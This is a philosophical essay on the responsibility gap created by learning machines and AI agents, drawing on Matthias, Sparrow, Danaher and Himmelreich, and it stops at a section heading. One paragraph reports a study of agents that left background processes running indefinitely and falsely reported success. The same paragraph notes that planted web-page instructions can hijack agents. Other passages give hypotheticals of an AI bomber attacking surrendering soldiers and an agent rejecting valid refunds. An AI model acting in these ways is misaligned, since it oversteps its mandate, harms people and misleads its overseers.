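# The responsibility gap from learning machines: should machines refuse harmful orders, or should their autonomy be limited?

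## What responsibility requires, and what changes when a machine learns

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no person meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers first discussed such harms in connection with companies and governments. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would produce them too. A learning machine is one whose behaviour comes from training or experience, not only from rules a person wrote. His examples included lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower, a program that picks out cancer cells in microscope images, and Sony's robot dog.

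A responsibility gap requires a robust sense that some person ought to answer for the harm, so a harm can have nobody to blame without creating a gap. When a storm wrecks a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want a culprit, but Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that all sides agree it would be unreasonable to expect one.

Writers propose opposite remedies for machines. Some want machines with enough moral sensitivity to refuse harmful orders. Moral sensitivity here means only that a machine can detect the morally relevant features of an order and act differently because of them. Others want to limit machine autonomy, the range of actions and decisions a machine carries out without a human deciding each one, so that designers and operators stay responsible. Still others think that people or the law can simply assign the responsibility, or that there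 was never a gap. The dispute depends on what responsibility is and what it requires, and most of the ideas it uses are older than computers.

### Kinds of responsibility

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients over two years in the 1980s, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes investigators found, including software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

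That operator was part of the cause, but that alone does not make her morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with a person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch but may have had no reason to expect it. Whether the operator was culpable, meaning that she deserved blame, depends on what a careful person in her place would have made of the messages. Answerability is milder than culpability and means owing others an explanation and a justification, whether or not one deserves blame. The hospital's doctors could owe a patient's family an account of what happened even if they had done nothing wrong. Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or subject to punishment. It can exist without moral fault, as when a court makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product although no employee was careless.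 Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm beforehand. Here it lay with whoever tested the software and, after the first overdose, with whoever received the reports. The parties who are culpable, answerable or liable for an accident, or who should have prevented it, may therefore all be different.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) build on such distinctions. They argue that the responsibility gap is a set of at least four connected gaps.

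| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Explanations that public bodies owe to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI for its decisions |
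| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

The two accountability gaps are failures of answerability. The table has no separate row for liability because the two philosophers treat it as the legal side of culpability. Some of these gaps have little to do with machine learning. When welfare offices moved their decisions into software, discretion passed from the case managers who met citizens to programmers and data analysts who did not, and some private contractors to US states could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed. Active responsibility can fail in two ways. A manager may sincerely believe that the harm her product does to people's privacy is not her concern. A soldier may know the law of war and still misuse an AI weapon because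 he lacks training or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

Da Silva objects that such different problems have different causes and solutions, and that giving them one name invites confusion. A rule that AI systems must be explainable could improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap. The objection is right, and it is a reason to ask which gap each proposed remedy closes. But the gaps also make one another worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the people around a machine have less reason to strive for safety if they can regularly and legitimately escape blame.

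### Control, knowledge and resentment

Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics* that compulsion and ignorance, the two main excuses, make acts involuntary. A man carried off by the wind is compelled, because he contributes nothing. One example of ignorance is a man who meant only to show how a catapult worked and let it go off. But Aristotle does not excuse every kind of ignorance. He notes that lawgivers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who had the power not to get drunk, and punished people who were ignorant through carelessness, since they had the power to take care. He adds that a man who throws a stone cannot call it back, yet throwing it was in his power. Anyone who releases a machine and later pleads that it was out of reach has to answer this objection.

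Modern philosophers have turned the two excuses into two conditions for responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually take each condition to be necessary and the two together to be sufficient. The control condition requires that the person was able to influence the outcome in a suitable way. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the action might lead to.

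The philosopher John Martin Fischer, who developed an influential account of responsibility with Mark Ravizza, distinguishes two kinds of control in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997). A driver who steers a car to the right has guidance control insofar as he actually guides the car, and regulative control insofar as he also has the power to guide it elsewhere. On Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control. In one example, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and jumps in to save it. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him jump in anyway. He still deserves praise, even though he could not have done otherwise.

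Fischer and Ravizza judge responsibility by the process that led to the act. The process must be the person's own, and it must be responsive to reasons, so that it could have led to a different act had there been good reason for one. A hypnotised person fails this test because he would do the same whatever reasons there were.

Fischer's companion case bears more directly on people who supervise machines. John sees a drowning child and cannot be bothered to help. He does not know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. A supervisor who neglects to watch a machine that no human could have stopped in time is in much the same position.

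Matthias borrows the idea of control "in a suitable sense" from Fischer and Ravizza, but his requirement is stricter than theirs. He requires the person to know the particular facts and to be able to choose among alternative actions. This difference matters a lot in the debate about free will but less for machines, because someone who neither steers a machine nor could have steered it lacks both kinds of control.

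Another tradition begins with the people who do the blaming. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to the good or ill will that other people show us, and he saw our practice of holding one another responsible as largely made up of them. Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" show that an injury expressed no ill will, but we still regard the person as a responsible agent. A plea such as "He's only a child" leads us instead to suspend resentment altogether and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we think about how to manage, treat or train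 someone.

On one reading of Strawson, nothing outside a community's habits of blame could show them to be wrong, so critics have asked whether those habits are immune to criticism. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace answers that the practice of blame includes its own standard, fairness. Matthias relies on the same standard when he argues that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

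People sometimes blame machines. *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (Hellström, 2012) cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions. One scenario involved patients who received too much radiation, and the other involved qualified job applicants whom the computer rejected. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided by itself whether to continue than when it first asked a human to confirm. These findings show what people blame, not whether the blame is deserved. On Strawson's account, resentment is a response to someone's ill will, and neither study gives any reason to think that the computer or the robot had any.

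### From the candle to the trained network

People usually take for granted that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what happens while it works as specified, and that the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias illustrates this rule with a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because everyone knows what a candle normally does, and exploding is not part of it. More complicated devices come with an operating manual that lists what they will do in normal use. Because the manual lets the operator predict the device, Matthias describes it as transferring control from the manufacturer to the operator, who then becomes responsible for what the device does in normal use.

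The rule never guaranteed that someone would be to blame for an accident. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is at fault and that society shares the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

The manual depends on the manufacturer knowing what the machine will do, which is a fair assumption for conventional software. A programmer writes each instruction the computer carries out, and anyone who can read the code can follow how it works. When something goes wrong, people can find and correct the faulty instruction, and the programmer is at fault. Even the expert systems of early AI worked from stored rules, about engine faults for example, that people could inspect and change.

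Engineers build a neural network from layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. They feed in an example, such as an image of cells, and compare the output with the answer they want. A procedure then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the outputs come close to the right answers, and the engineers test the network on new images. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising cancer, and the trainers need not be able to state one. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, and Matthias notes that people can infer it only from how the network behaves in tests, much as they do with animals and with each other. He describes the programmer as having changed from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

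Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, can continue while the system is in use. Matthias imagines sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower during a week-long conference on floor 34. A good control system will learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and must unlearn this when the conference ends. Because it learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make some errors, and the maker has to permit them if the system is to adapt at all.

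Learning in training and learning in use create different difficulties for a manufacturer. If a network's weights stay fixed after training, the manufacturer can test it in the form customers will use, whereas a network that keeps learning may have changed since its last test. Most of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are closer to the fixed kind. Developers train them on huge amounts of text before release, and a change to the weights usually means a new version. Users still make requests that no tester thought of.

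### AI agents and the problem of many hands

A present-day AI agent consists of a language model and software that connects it to tools. Someone gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, and the model produces a next step, such as a web search, some code or an email. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then produces another step. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops the agent.

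Calling such an agent autonomous implies nothing about free will. The label is also not very informative by itself, since even a landmine acts entirely on its own. Hellström therefore proposes the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a system can manage by itself. A landmine has very little autonomous power, while an agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has a good deal.

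An agent involves several parties. The developer designs and trains the model. The deploying company builds the model into a product and chooses its tools and permissions. The operator runs the agent and gives it orders, and the user interacts with it or relies on its output. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Suppose a shop's manager, as operator, tells an agent to cut the cost of refunds, and the agent starts rejecting valid claims. The developer had never heard of the shop. The deploying company had granted the agent a permission that any refund service needs. The manager gave an order that sounded like ordinary cost-cutting, and the customer, who is the user, didn't get the refund they were owed.

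Automated cars involve more parties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the driver, the carmaker, a company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, the other drivers whose data feed into the system, and separate agencies for technical standards, traffic and driving licences.

Because so many people contribute to these machines, they raise a problem that political theorists had described well before Matthias wrote. In 1980 Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined it more sharply as a case where the group can reasonably be held responsible for the outcome, "whereas none of the individuals can" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their book, *Moral Responsibility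 and the Problem of Many Hands*).

The standard example is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Da Silva describes a similar result in a committee of three, which will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. If each member says no to a different question and yes to the other two, every question passes by two votes to one. The cut goes through although all three members opposed it, and each can point to a consistent voting record.

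These cases are easy to confuse with accidents in which several people were each partly at fault. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that the Therac-25 overdoses were hard to blame on a single person, because the actions or negligence of those involved might not have been fatal without the other contributing events. Yet many of those people could have acted differently and may each deserve some blame, so the problem there is finding and dividing responsibility. Van de Poel's definition applies only when every individual has an adequate excuse.

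Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that machine learning did not create the culpability gap, because neither the ferry nor the committee involved a learning machine. In their account, machine learning adds opacity and unpredictability, which make it harder for each contributor to foresee and control the result. A harm done by an AI agent can therefore leave nobody to blame because too many people had a small part in it, because nobody could have predicted what the system had learned to do, or both. Clearer job descriptions might deal with the first problem, but they would not make the system more predictable.

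## The argument that learning machines leave harms nobody answers for

Matthias believed that the old division of responsibility between manufacturers and operators would fail once machines could learn. He did not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. For a growing class of learning machines, neither the makers nor the operators can predict or influence the machine's behaviour well enough to have that control.
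3. Nobody else had more control than they did.
4. People will keep using such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. Therefore some harms will occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The first premise is the control condition, which here includes knowledge of the facts. Matthias offers little defence of the third, since he attributes the errors to the machine but does not ask whether a machine could deserve blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) add the explicit premise that self-learning systems cannot be morally responsible for their actions.

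The fourth premise explains why he expected a gap rather than a ban. He thought traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close the gap, but he ended by calling for moral practice and legislation to address it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, overstates his view when it classes him as a fatalist who thinks the gap is irresolvable.

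Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, which he supports with four cases and a short history of programming.

### Four machines

The first case is the Mars vehicle again, now with a program that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, the vehicle stores a picture of it with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to choose later routes. The vehicle then falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route based on what it had recorded since landing.

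In the second case, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Its engineers might even have proved mathematically that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but they could not have used that proof to predict what the lift would do that afternoon.

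The third case is the program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A patient who gets a false alarm may suffer great distress and expense. Matthias argues that the designers did the best they could, since no diagnostic method is free of error and they favored the less dangerous kind. A pathologist could check each result, but the designers meant the program for places that have no pathologist.

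The last case is an imagined, more advanced version of Sony's robot dog, which learns to improve its own walk. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the flat and injures a small child. Matthias leaves open whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the dog on, or nobody is responsible.

These cases are not equally strong. The loss of a vehicle on Mars wrongs no one, so it is hard to see why anybody must answer for it. Somebody does seem to owe an answer for the cancer program's false alarm and for the child's injury. But the cancer program behaved as its designers expected, at about the error rate they had chosen, so it is weak evidence that machines escape control by learning. The dog that injured the child is the best example of what Matthias had in mind.

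### How the programmer loses control

Matthias describes programmers as losing control gradually, a little more with each new technique. The loss starts with symbolic systems, such as expert systems. The programmer supplies the facts and still controls the rules, but she no longer controls the sequence of steps, because the software searches for conclusions by itself, sometimes by a path she does not know.

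The programmer of a neural network has no explicit rules to inspect and can only test how it behaves. If the network continues to learn by reinforcement while in use, the test results soon become out of date.

Genetic programming grew out of genetic algorithms, which Matthias explains with a maze. The computer generates many random sequences of left and right turns. It discards those that keep hitting walls, recombines those that get further, and repeats until some sequence reaches the exit. Genetic programming applies this procedure to programs, producing software that no human wrote. Because the machine generates the code, the designer is further removed from the product than the designer of a neural network, who at least chose its layers and decided what its inputs and outputs mean.

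Finally, agents that move around, whether on the internet or in a living room, act where their maker cannot see them. The maker may hear of a fault long after it could have been stopped. As the maker loses influence over the machine, its surroundings shape it more, and in daily use it meets too many people and situations for anyone to predict their combined effect.

People generally assume that technology works without errors if its makers do their job properly, so they treat an error as evidence that somebody made a mistake. This assumption fails for machines that learn by trial, because they necessarily make errors as they adapt. An executive stuck on the 34th floor can't infer from the delay alone that anyone was careless.

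A manufacturer might reply that it does control its lifts, if only statistically. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote, with the example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He answers that such a figure doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the figure alone identifies nobody, since one firm might reach 97% through careful testing and another through luck. But it shows that the seller knew of a risk and that someone judged it acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use a related idea, a "tolerance level" for engineered systems, to explain how people assign responsibility and blame for malfunctions.

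Matthias's account of supervision also has a weakness. He writes that human experts often cannot supervise a machine, either in principle or for economic reasons, and he treats these reasons alike, although they excuse very different things. No human could follow the control system of sixteen lifts as it runs. But a company that could afford a supervisor and prefers to save the money has chosen less control, so Aristotle's reply about the thrown stone applies to it.

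### The weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The AI has no technical fault, understands its orders and has full knowledge of the situation. It bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

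Sparrow then adds the premise that in a just war, someone must be able to bear responsibility for each death. One reason is respect, since killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The other reason is practical. Rules against attacking civilians have to apply to somebody, and armies would behave much worse if courts could never identify the culprits. Himmelreich (2019) thinks this premise echoes the political theorist Michael Walzer, who held that justice in war ultimately depends on responsible people. Sparrow accepts that there may be no one to blame for an accident, but his condition rules out a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result.

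There are three candidates for the blame. It would be fair to blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, Sparrow thinks a machine is autonomous only if it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

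Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons and for any weapon that is merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders would influence but not determine what the weapon does, so he would risk punishment for decisions he did not control.

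The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it could be responsible only if it made sense to punish it, which would require that it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. He sees no prospect of such a machine in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child can decide and act, so the adult who sends him into battle does not control what he does there, yet the child is too young to bear the blame. Sparrow's argument does not rest mainly on unpredictability, since he notes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. One objection to the comparison is that most people severely blame the adults who send children to fight. However, that blame is for using children at all, and it may not amount to full responsibility for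 each killing.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame, and that armies should not deploy them. Matthias, by contrast, expected society to live with its machines. Sparrow considers requiring a human to approve each attack, but expects military pressure to erode the requirement. Simpson and Müller named his argument the "responsibility trilemma" and deny that such a gap could exist.

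How much the trilemma proves depends on what autonomy means. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, uses a distinction from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A machine has strong autonomy if it can act for its own internal reasons and in light of its own experience. It has emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data and on the probability-based reasoning it uses to learn and correct errors. Matthias's argument needs only emergent autonomy, whereas the bomber in Sparrow's story has strong autonomy. By Sparrow's own reasoning, an officer who deploys a weapon with only emergent autonomy is responsible for the result, just as an officer who fires artillery is. The trilemma is therefore a conditional argument about future machines and does not show that today's weapons leave a gap. Similarly, in Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect*, the strongest form of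 the argument that these weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity depends on seeing the robot as the killer rather than as a means by which people kill.

### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that the spread of robots will create retribution gaps, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but there is no fitting target. He reasons that when an agent causes a harm, people look for someone to punish. As robots spread, they will cause more harm, and people will therefore want to punish the robots or those who made them, but neither will be a fitting target.

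Danaher supports the first step with psychology. People readily see an agent behind an event, and they punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by doing so. Research by Carlsmith and Darley also suggests that people match the punishment to the wrong and the degree of blame, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. The fourth step resembles the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow. Robots probably lack the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that blame requires. Their makers neither intend nor recklessly ignore behaviour that they did not anticipate, and any remaining blame is spread thinly over large teams. Danaher claims that blame becomes harder to justify as robots do more on their own, not that it is never justified.

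A believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody who deserves it has escaped. Danaher accepts this and says the problem is what frustrated people may do. They may make a scapegoat of a programmer, or lose trust in courts that identify no culprit. Companies might even design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. He adds that those who oppose retribution could use the gap to argue for other ways of dealing with crime.

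*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes an apparent case of retaliation against machines. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld argues that such feelings do not justify punishment. On this account, anger evolved because punishing had useful effects, so the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer regardless of the effects is poor evidence that they do, and people should learn to restrain it when there is nobody to blame. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the wish to punish as a reason to punish, but the social danger remains, because people may retaliate even when punishment is not justified.

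Kneer and Christen tested how people assign blame. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends out an aircraft whose pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI for others. Both groups judged the bombing about equally wrong. Participants rated the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating on a seven-point scale was still above the midpoint in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human, but less responsible than the human pilot. The combined responsibility they assigned to the general and the pilot was about the same in both versions.

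So people do look for somebody to hold responsible, as Danaher expected. They are also more willing to blame a machine than Sparrow thought when he wrote that we typically baulk at the idea. The participants rated wrongness and responsibility but did not say whether they wanted anyone punished, so the experiment supports the claim about blame more directly than the claim about retribution.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

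Matthias says in a footnote that he will treat moral and legal responsibility together and distinguish them only where necessary. He distinguishes them in the case of the lift, remarking that even if German law found nobody liable, one could still ask who was morally responsible. His argument becomes narrower and better if the two are separated throughout.

His first premise is plausible for blame but false as a general claim about compensation, because the law can make a manufacturer pay for harm it could not have prevented. Danaher explains how a compensation gap could arise under negligence law, where a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Courts often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and the maker of a learning machine may be able to argue that it could not. But he thinks this gap is fairly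 easy to fill with liability that doesn't require fault, liability for another party's acts, or public insurance. Matthias warned that the responsibility gap threatens the foundation of liability in law, but his warning applies only to the parts of the law that depend on fault, including most of criminal law.

Paying the injured child's medical bills would not settle whether anybody had wronged the child. The moral argument therefore still stands when separated from the question of compensation, though it too covers less than it first seemed to. Matthias begins by describing a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or who deserves reactions such as resentment and praise. Loss of control mainly affects whether someone deserves those reactions. The lift's manufacturer could not predict the half-hour delay, but it can still explain why it chose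 a system that learns, what tests it ran and what it told the building's owner. The argument thus threatens culpability, but those who make and use a learning machine can remain answerable for it even when none of them is culpable.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A manufacturer that sells fast-moving robots for use in small flats can predict that one will sooner or later run into somebody, even though nobody could have predicted that the robot dog would run into this child on this day. Whether such general foresight is enough for blame is an old question in criminal law. Danaher, following Jain, describes two standards short of intention. A reckless person recognises a substantial risk and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Lawyers disagree about how specific the reckless person's recognition must be. A commander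 may have to foresee harm to a particular group of civilians, or only that civilians in general could be hit. The second reading makes it much easier to blame commanders and, by the same logic, manufacturers.

On that reading, the makers in Matthias's four cases could foresee that a vehicle exploring Mars might fall into a hole, that a lift still learning would sometimes keep people waiting, that the cancer program would give false alarms and that a robot dog might knock someone over. If they took an unreasonable risk or failed to take reasonable precautions, they are culpable and there is no gap. Otherwise nobody is culpable, and the harm resembles other accidents that occur despite proper care. Matthias comes close to this point when he grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers. He sets this aside as a separate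 matter, though it may be the main one for the person who got hurt.

Foresight can also be too general to justify blame. Anyone who releases a learning machine knows it might do some harm, as every parent knows of a child. Danaher points out that a reasonable commander always foresees some risk in using an autonomous weapon, and that if this were enough for negligence, commanders would be at fault almost whenever something went wrong. A fairer test is whether the foresight was specific enough to guide a precaution. A company that knows its robot dog can change its gait can limit the dog's speed indoors, but if it knows only that something might go wrong, its only precaution is to keep the dog off the market.

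A gap therefore takes more than makers being unable to predict the details of a harm. The case for a gap is strongest when the kind of harm would have surprised even a careful maker, or when makers knew the kind of harm but had no way to estimate how likely it was. Even then, some people may deserve a little blame, and the total may be much less than the harm seems to call for. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* treats this shortfall as the real problem. Many people would answer the cancer case by holding the company responsible, so the paper changes the example to one where several people each build part of the program in a garage incubator. Each does somewhat less than was required, but they don't form an organisation that could be blamed as a whole.

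### Models that no longer learn in use

In a 2023 Irish Times interview, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, Matthias said the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss" because people had let more and more unpredictable AI into their lives. He also said AI was not the main problem, and complained about companies and rich people who escape accountability without using it. His 2004 argument, however, relied heavily on machines that keep learning while they work. Many of today's language models do not change their weights in use, so each way he described of losing control needs to be re-examined.

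Current training practice weakens the argument from reinforcement learning more than the others. Developers do train current models by trial and error, but mostly before release, when they can watch the errors and correct them. When a customer encounters an error, the model is not exploring, and its weights will not improve from the mistake. The error is left over from training, and the developer might have found it. The need for errors in learning does not excuse it, although it may still be true that no amount of testing would have found every error.

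A model can be opaque even if it does not learn in use. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, notes that the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, though he thinks this leads to an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to language models for advice, argues that people can describe what a model tends to favour but cannot easily explain why it produced a particular word. Each of the many teams behind the model can then point to its complexity to reduce their own share of the blame. Kneer and Christen cite writers who trace responsibility gaps directly to opacity. Still, tests of a fixed model keep their value, unlike tests of the learning lift, so opacity alone takes away less control than opacity combined with constant change.

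In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that the usual reasons for denying a responsibility gap fail for what chatbots say, and that the chatbot itself seems to be the best fit for responsibility. That leaves a choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening the notion of responsibility.

Surroundings again influence what a model does, now through its context, the text it has in front of it. For an AI agent, this includes the standing instructions of the company that deployed it, the user's request, the results of its tools and messages from other agents. Many agents also keep notes to reread later, so their behaviour can change over weeks although their weights do not. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several of these sources of instruction and applies Matthias's argument to them, on the ground that users, developers, deployers and third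 parties all lack complete control over an agent. But complete control is too strict a requirement. Drivers do not have it over their cars, and Fischer's guidance control does not require it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could install software, run any command and change their own configuration. Some of them turned a brief request in conversation into a background process with nothing to end it, then reported success. The agents did not recognise when a task was beyond their competence, so they did not hand it back to a person. Language models also receive instructions and data in the same form, as text in the context, so an agent cannot reliably distinguish its owner's order from one that a stranger has planted in a web page. This is close to what Matthias predicted about machines that adapt to their environment. However, people can keep a record of an agent's context and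 read it afterwards, whereas no one could look inside the learning lift to see what it had learned. They can also delete the agent's notes and return it to its earlier state.

Few agents are produced by simulated evolution, but an agent that writes and runs a program also puts machine-written code between people and the result. Programmers can usually read this code if they take the time, but they are less likely to do so when the agent works quickly. An agent can carry out many steps while a person reads the first, much as the lift controller and the nuclear plant computer in Matthias's examples outpaced their operators.

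*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner has died, or that its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. If the owner has died, there may be nobody left with control. When the owner is hidden, a culpable person still exists but is hard to find.

Distance matters less than the example of Mars suggested. In December 2025 the rover Perseverance made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that an AI model had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the signal delay still makes it impossible to steer a rover in real time. But before sending the drive commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. If Perseverance had fallen into a hole, its operators could not have said, as those in Matthias's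 case could, that the machine chose its route from experience they had never seen, because they had seen the plan and had time to reject it.

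## The argument that no gap exists, or that it does no harm

Engineers who approve a rover's route before sending it have some control over where the rover goes. Many of Matthias's critics think that people keep enough control even when nobody sees the machine's plan beforehand. Other critics grant that control sometimes fails but deny that this does any harm. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (Friedman, 2024) distinguishes sceptics who doubt that the gaps exist from writers who accept them without much concern. In practice the two positions overlap, since writers in both groups often conclude that a given harm was a blameless accident.

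The lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor is a good case for comparing them. The only loss is money, with no war crime to sway anyone's judgement, and Matthias mentions no carelessness by the people who built or ran the lift.

### Control over the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that military commanders have that control. Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave a certain order, and in none in which she did not.

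If she orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound, then by this definition she controls whether it bombs the compound. If she instead sends it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control which targets it attacks, because in slightly different conditions it would have picked others, or none. But she still controls whether people in the region risk being attacked, since without her order no weapon would be overhead. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to satisfy the control condition.

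Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, yet nobody would excuse him. The killer means harm and the commander may not, so Himmelreich adds a second case, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander has to explain the decision, and may owe an apology, even if the decision was right.

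Most people would still say that the commander is responsible for the bombing itself, not just for taking a risk. Himmelreich replies that three claims cannot all be true: that she did not control this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the last and holds her responsible for taking the risk. Other philosophers also avoid a gap, but by rejecting one of the first two claims. Fischer and Ravizza defend a weaker notion of control, on which she may have controlled the bombing after all. "Tracing" theories hold that people can be responsible for something beyond their control if it can be traced to an act they did control, as with Aristotle's man who throws a stone.

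Himmelreich's own solution establishes very little. The commander controls whether the weapon goes out and bombs either something or nothing, and she has that control whenever she deploys it. So he has shown that commanders control deployment, which Sparrow could grant. They then disagree about whether answering for the deployment is enough when people die. It seems enough for answerability, but for culpability it depends on whether the risk was reasonable, which Himmelreich leaves open.

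He also says that anyone can foresee that a weapon might hit the wrong target, and that armies will test for it. But such general foresight, like that of the robot dog's maker, is a weak basis for blame. He also limits his claim to cases where holding back would carry no risk of harm, a condition that is often not met outside his examples. For instance, a city that delays driverless cars may leave people to die in crashes that human drivers cause.

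In the lift case, the building's owner chose a system that learns and so controlled whether tenants would face an occasional long wait, though not whether this particular wait would happen. By Himmelreich's reasoning, the owner must account to the executive for that choice, and the manufacturer for its decision to sell such lifts.

### Accidents that people may accept

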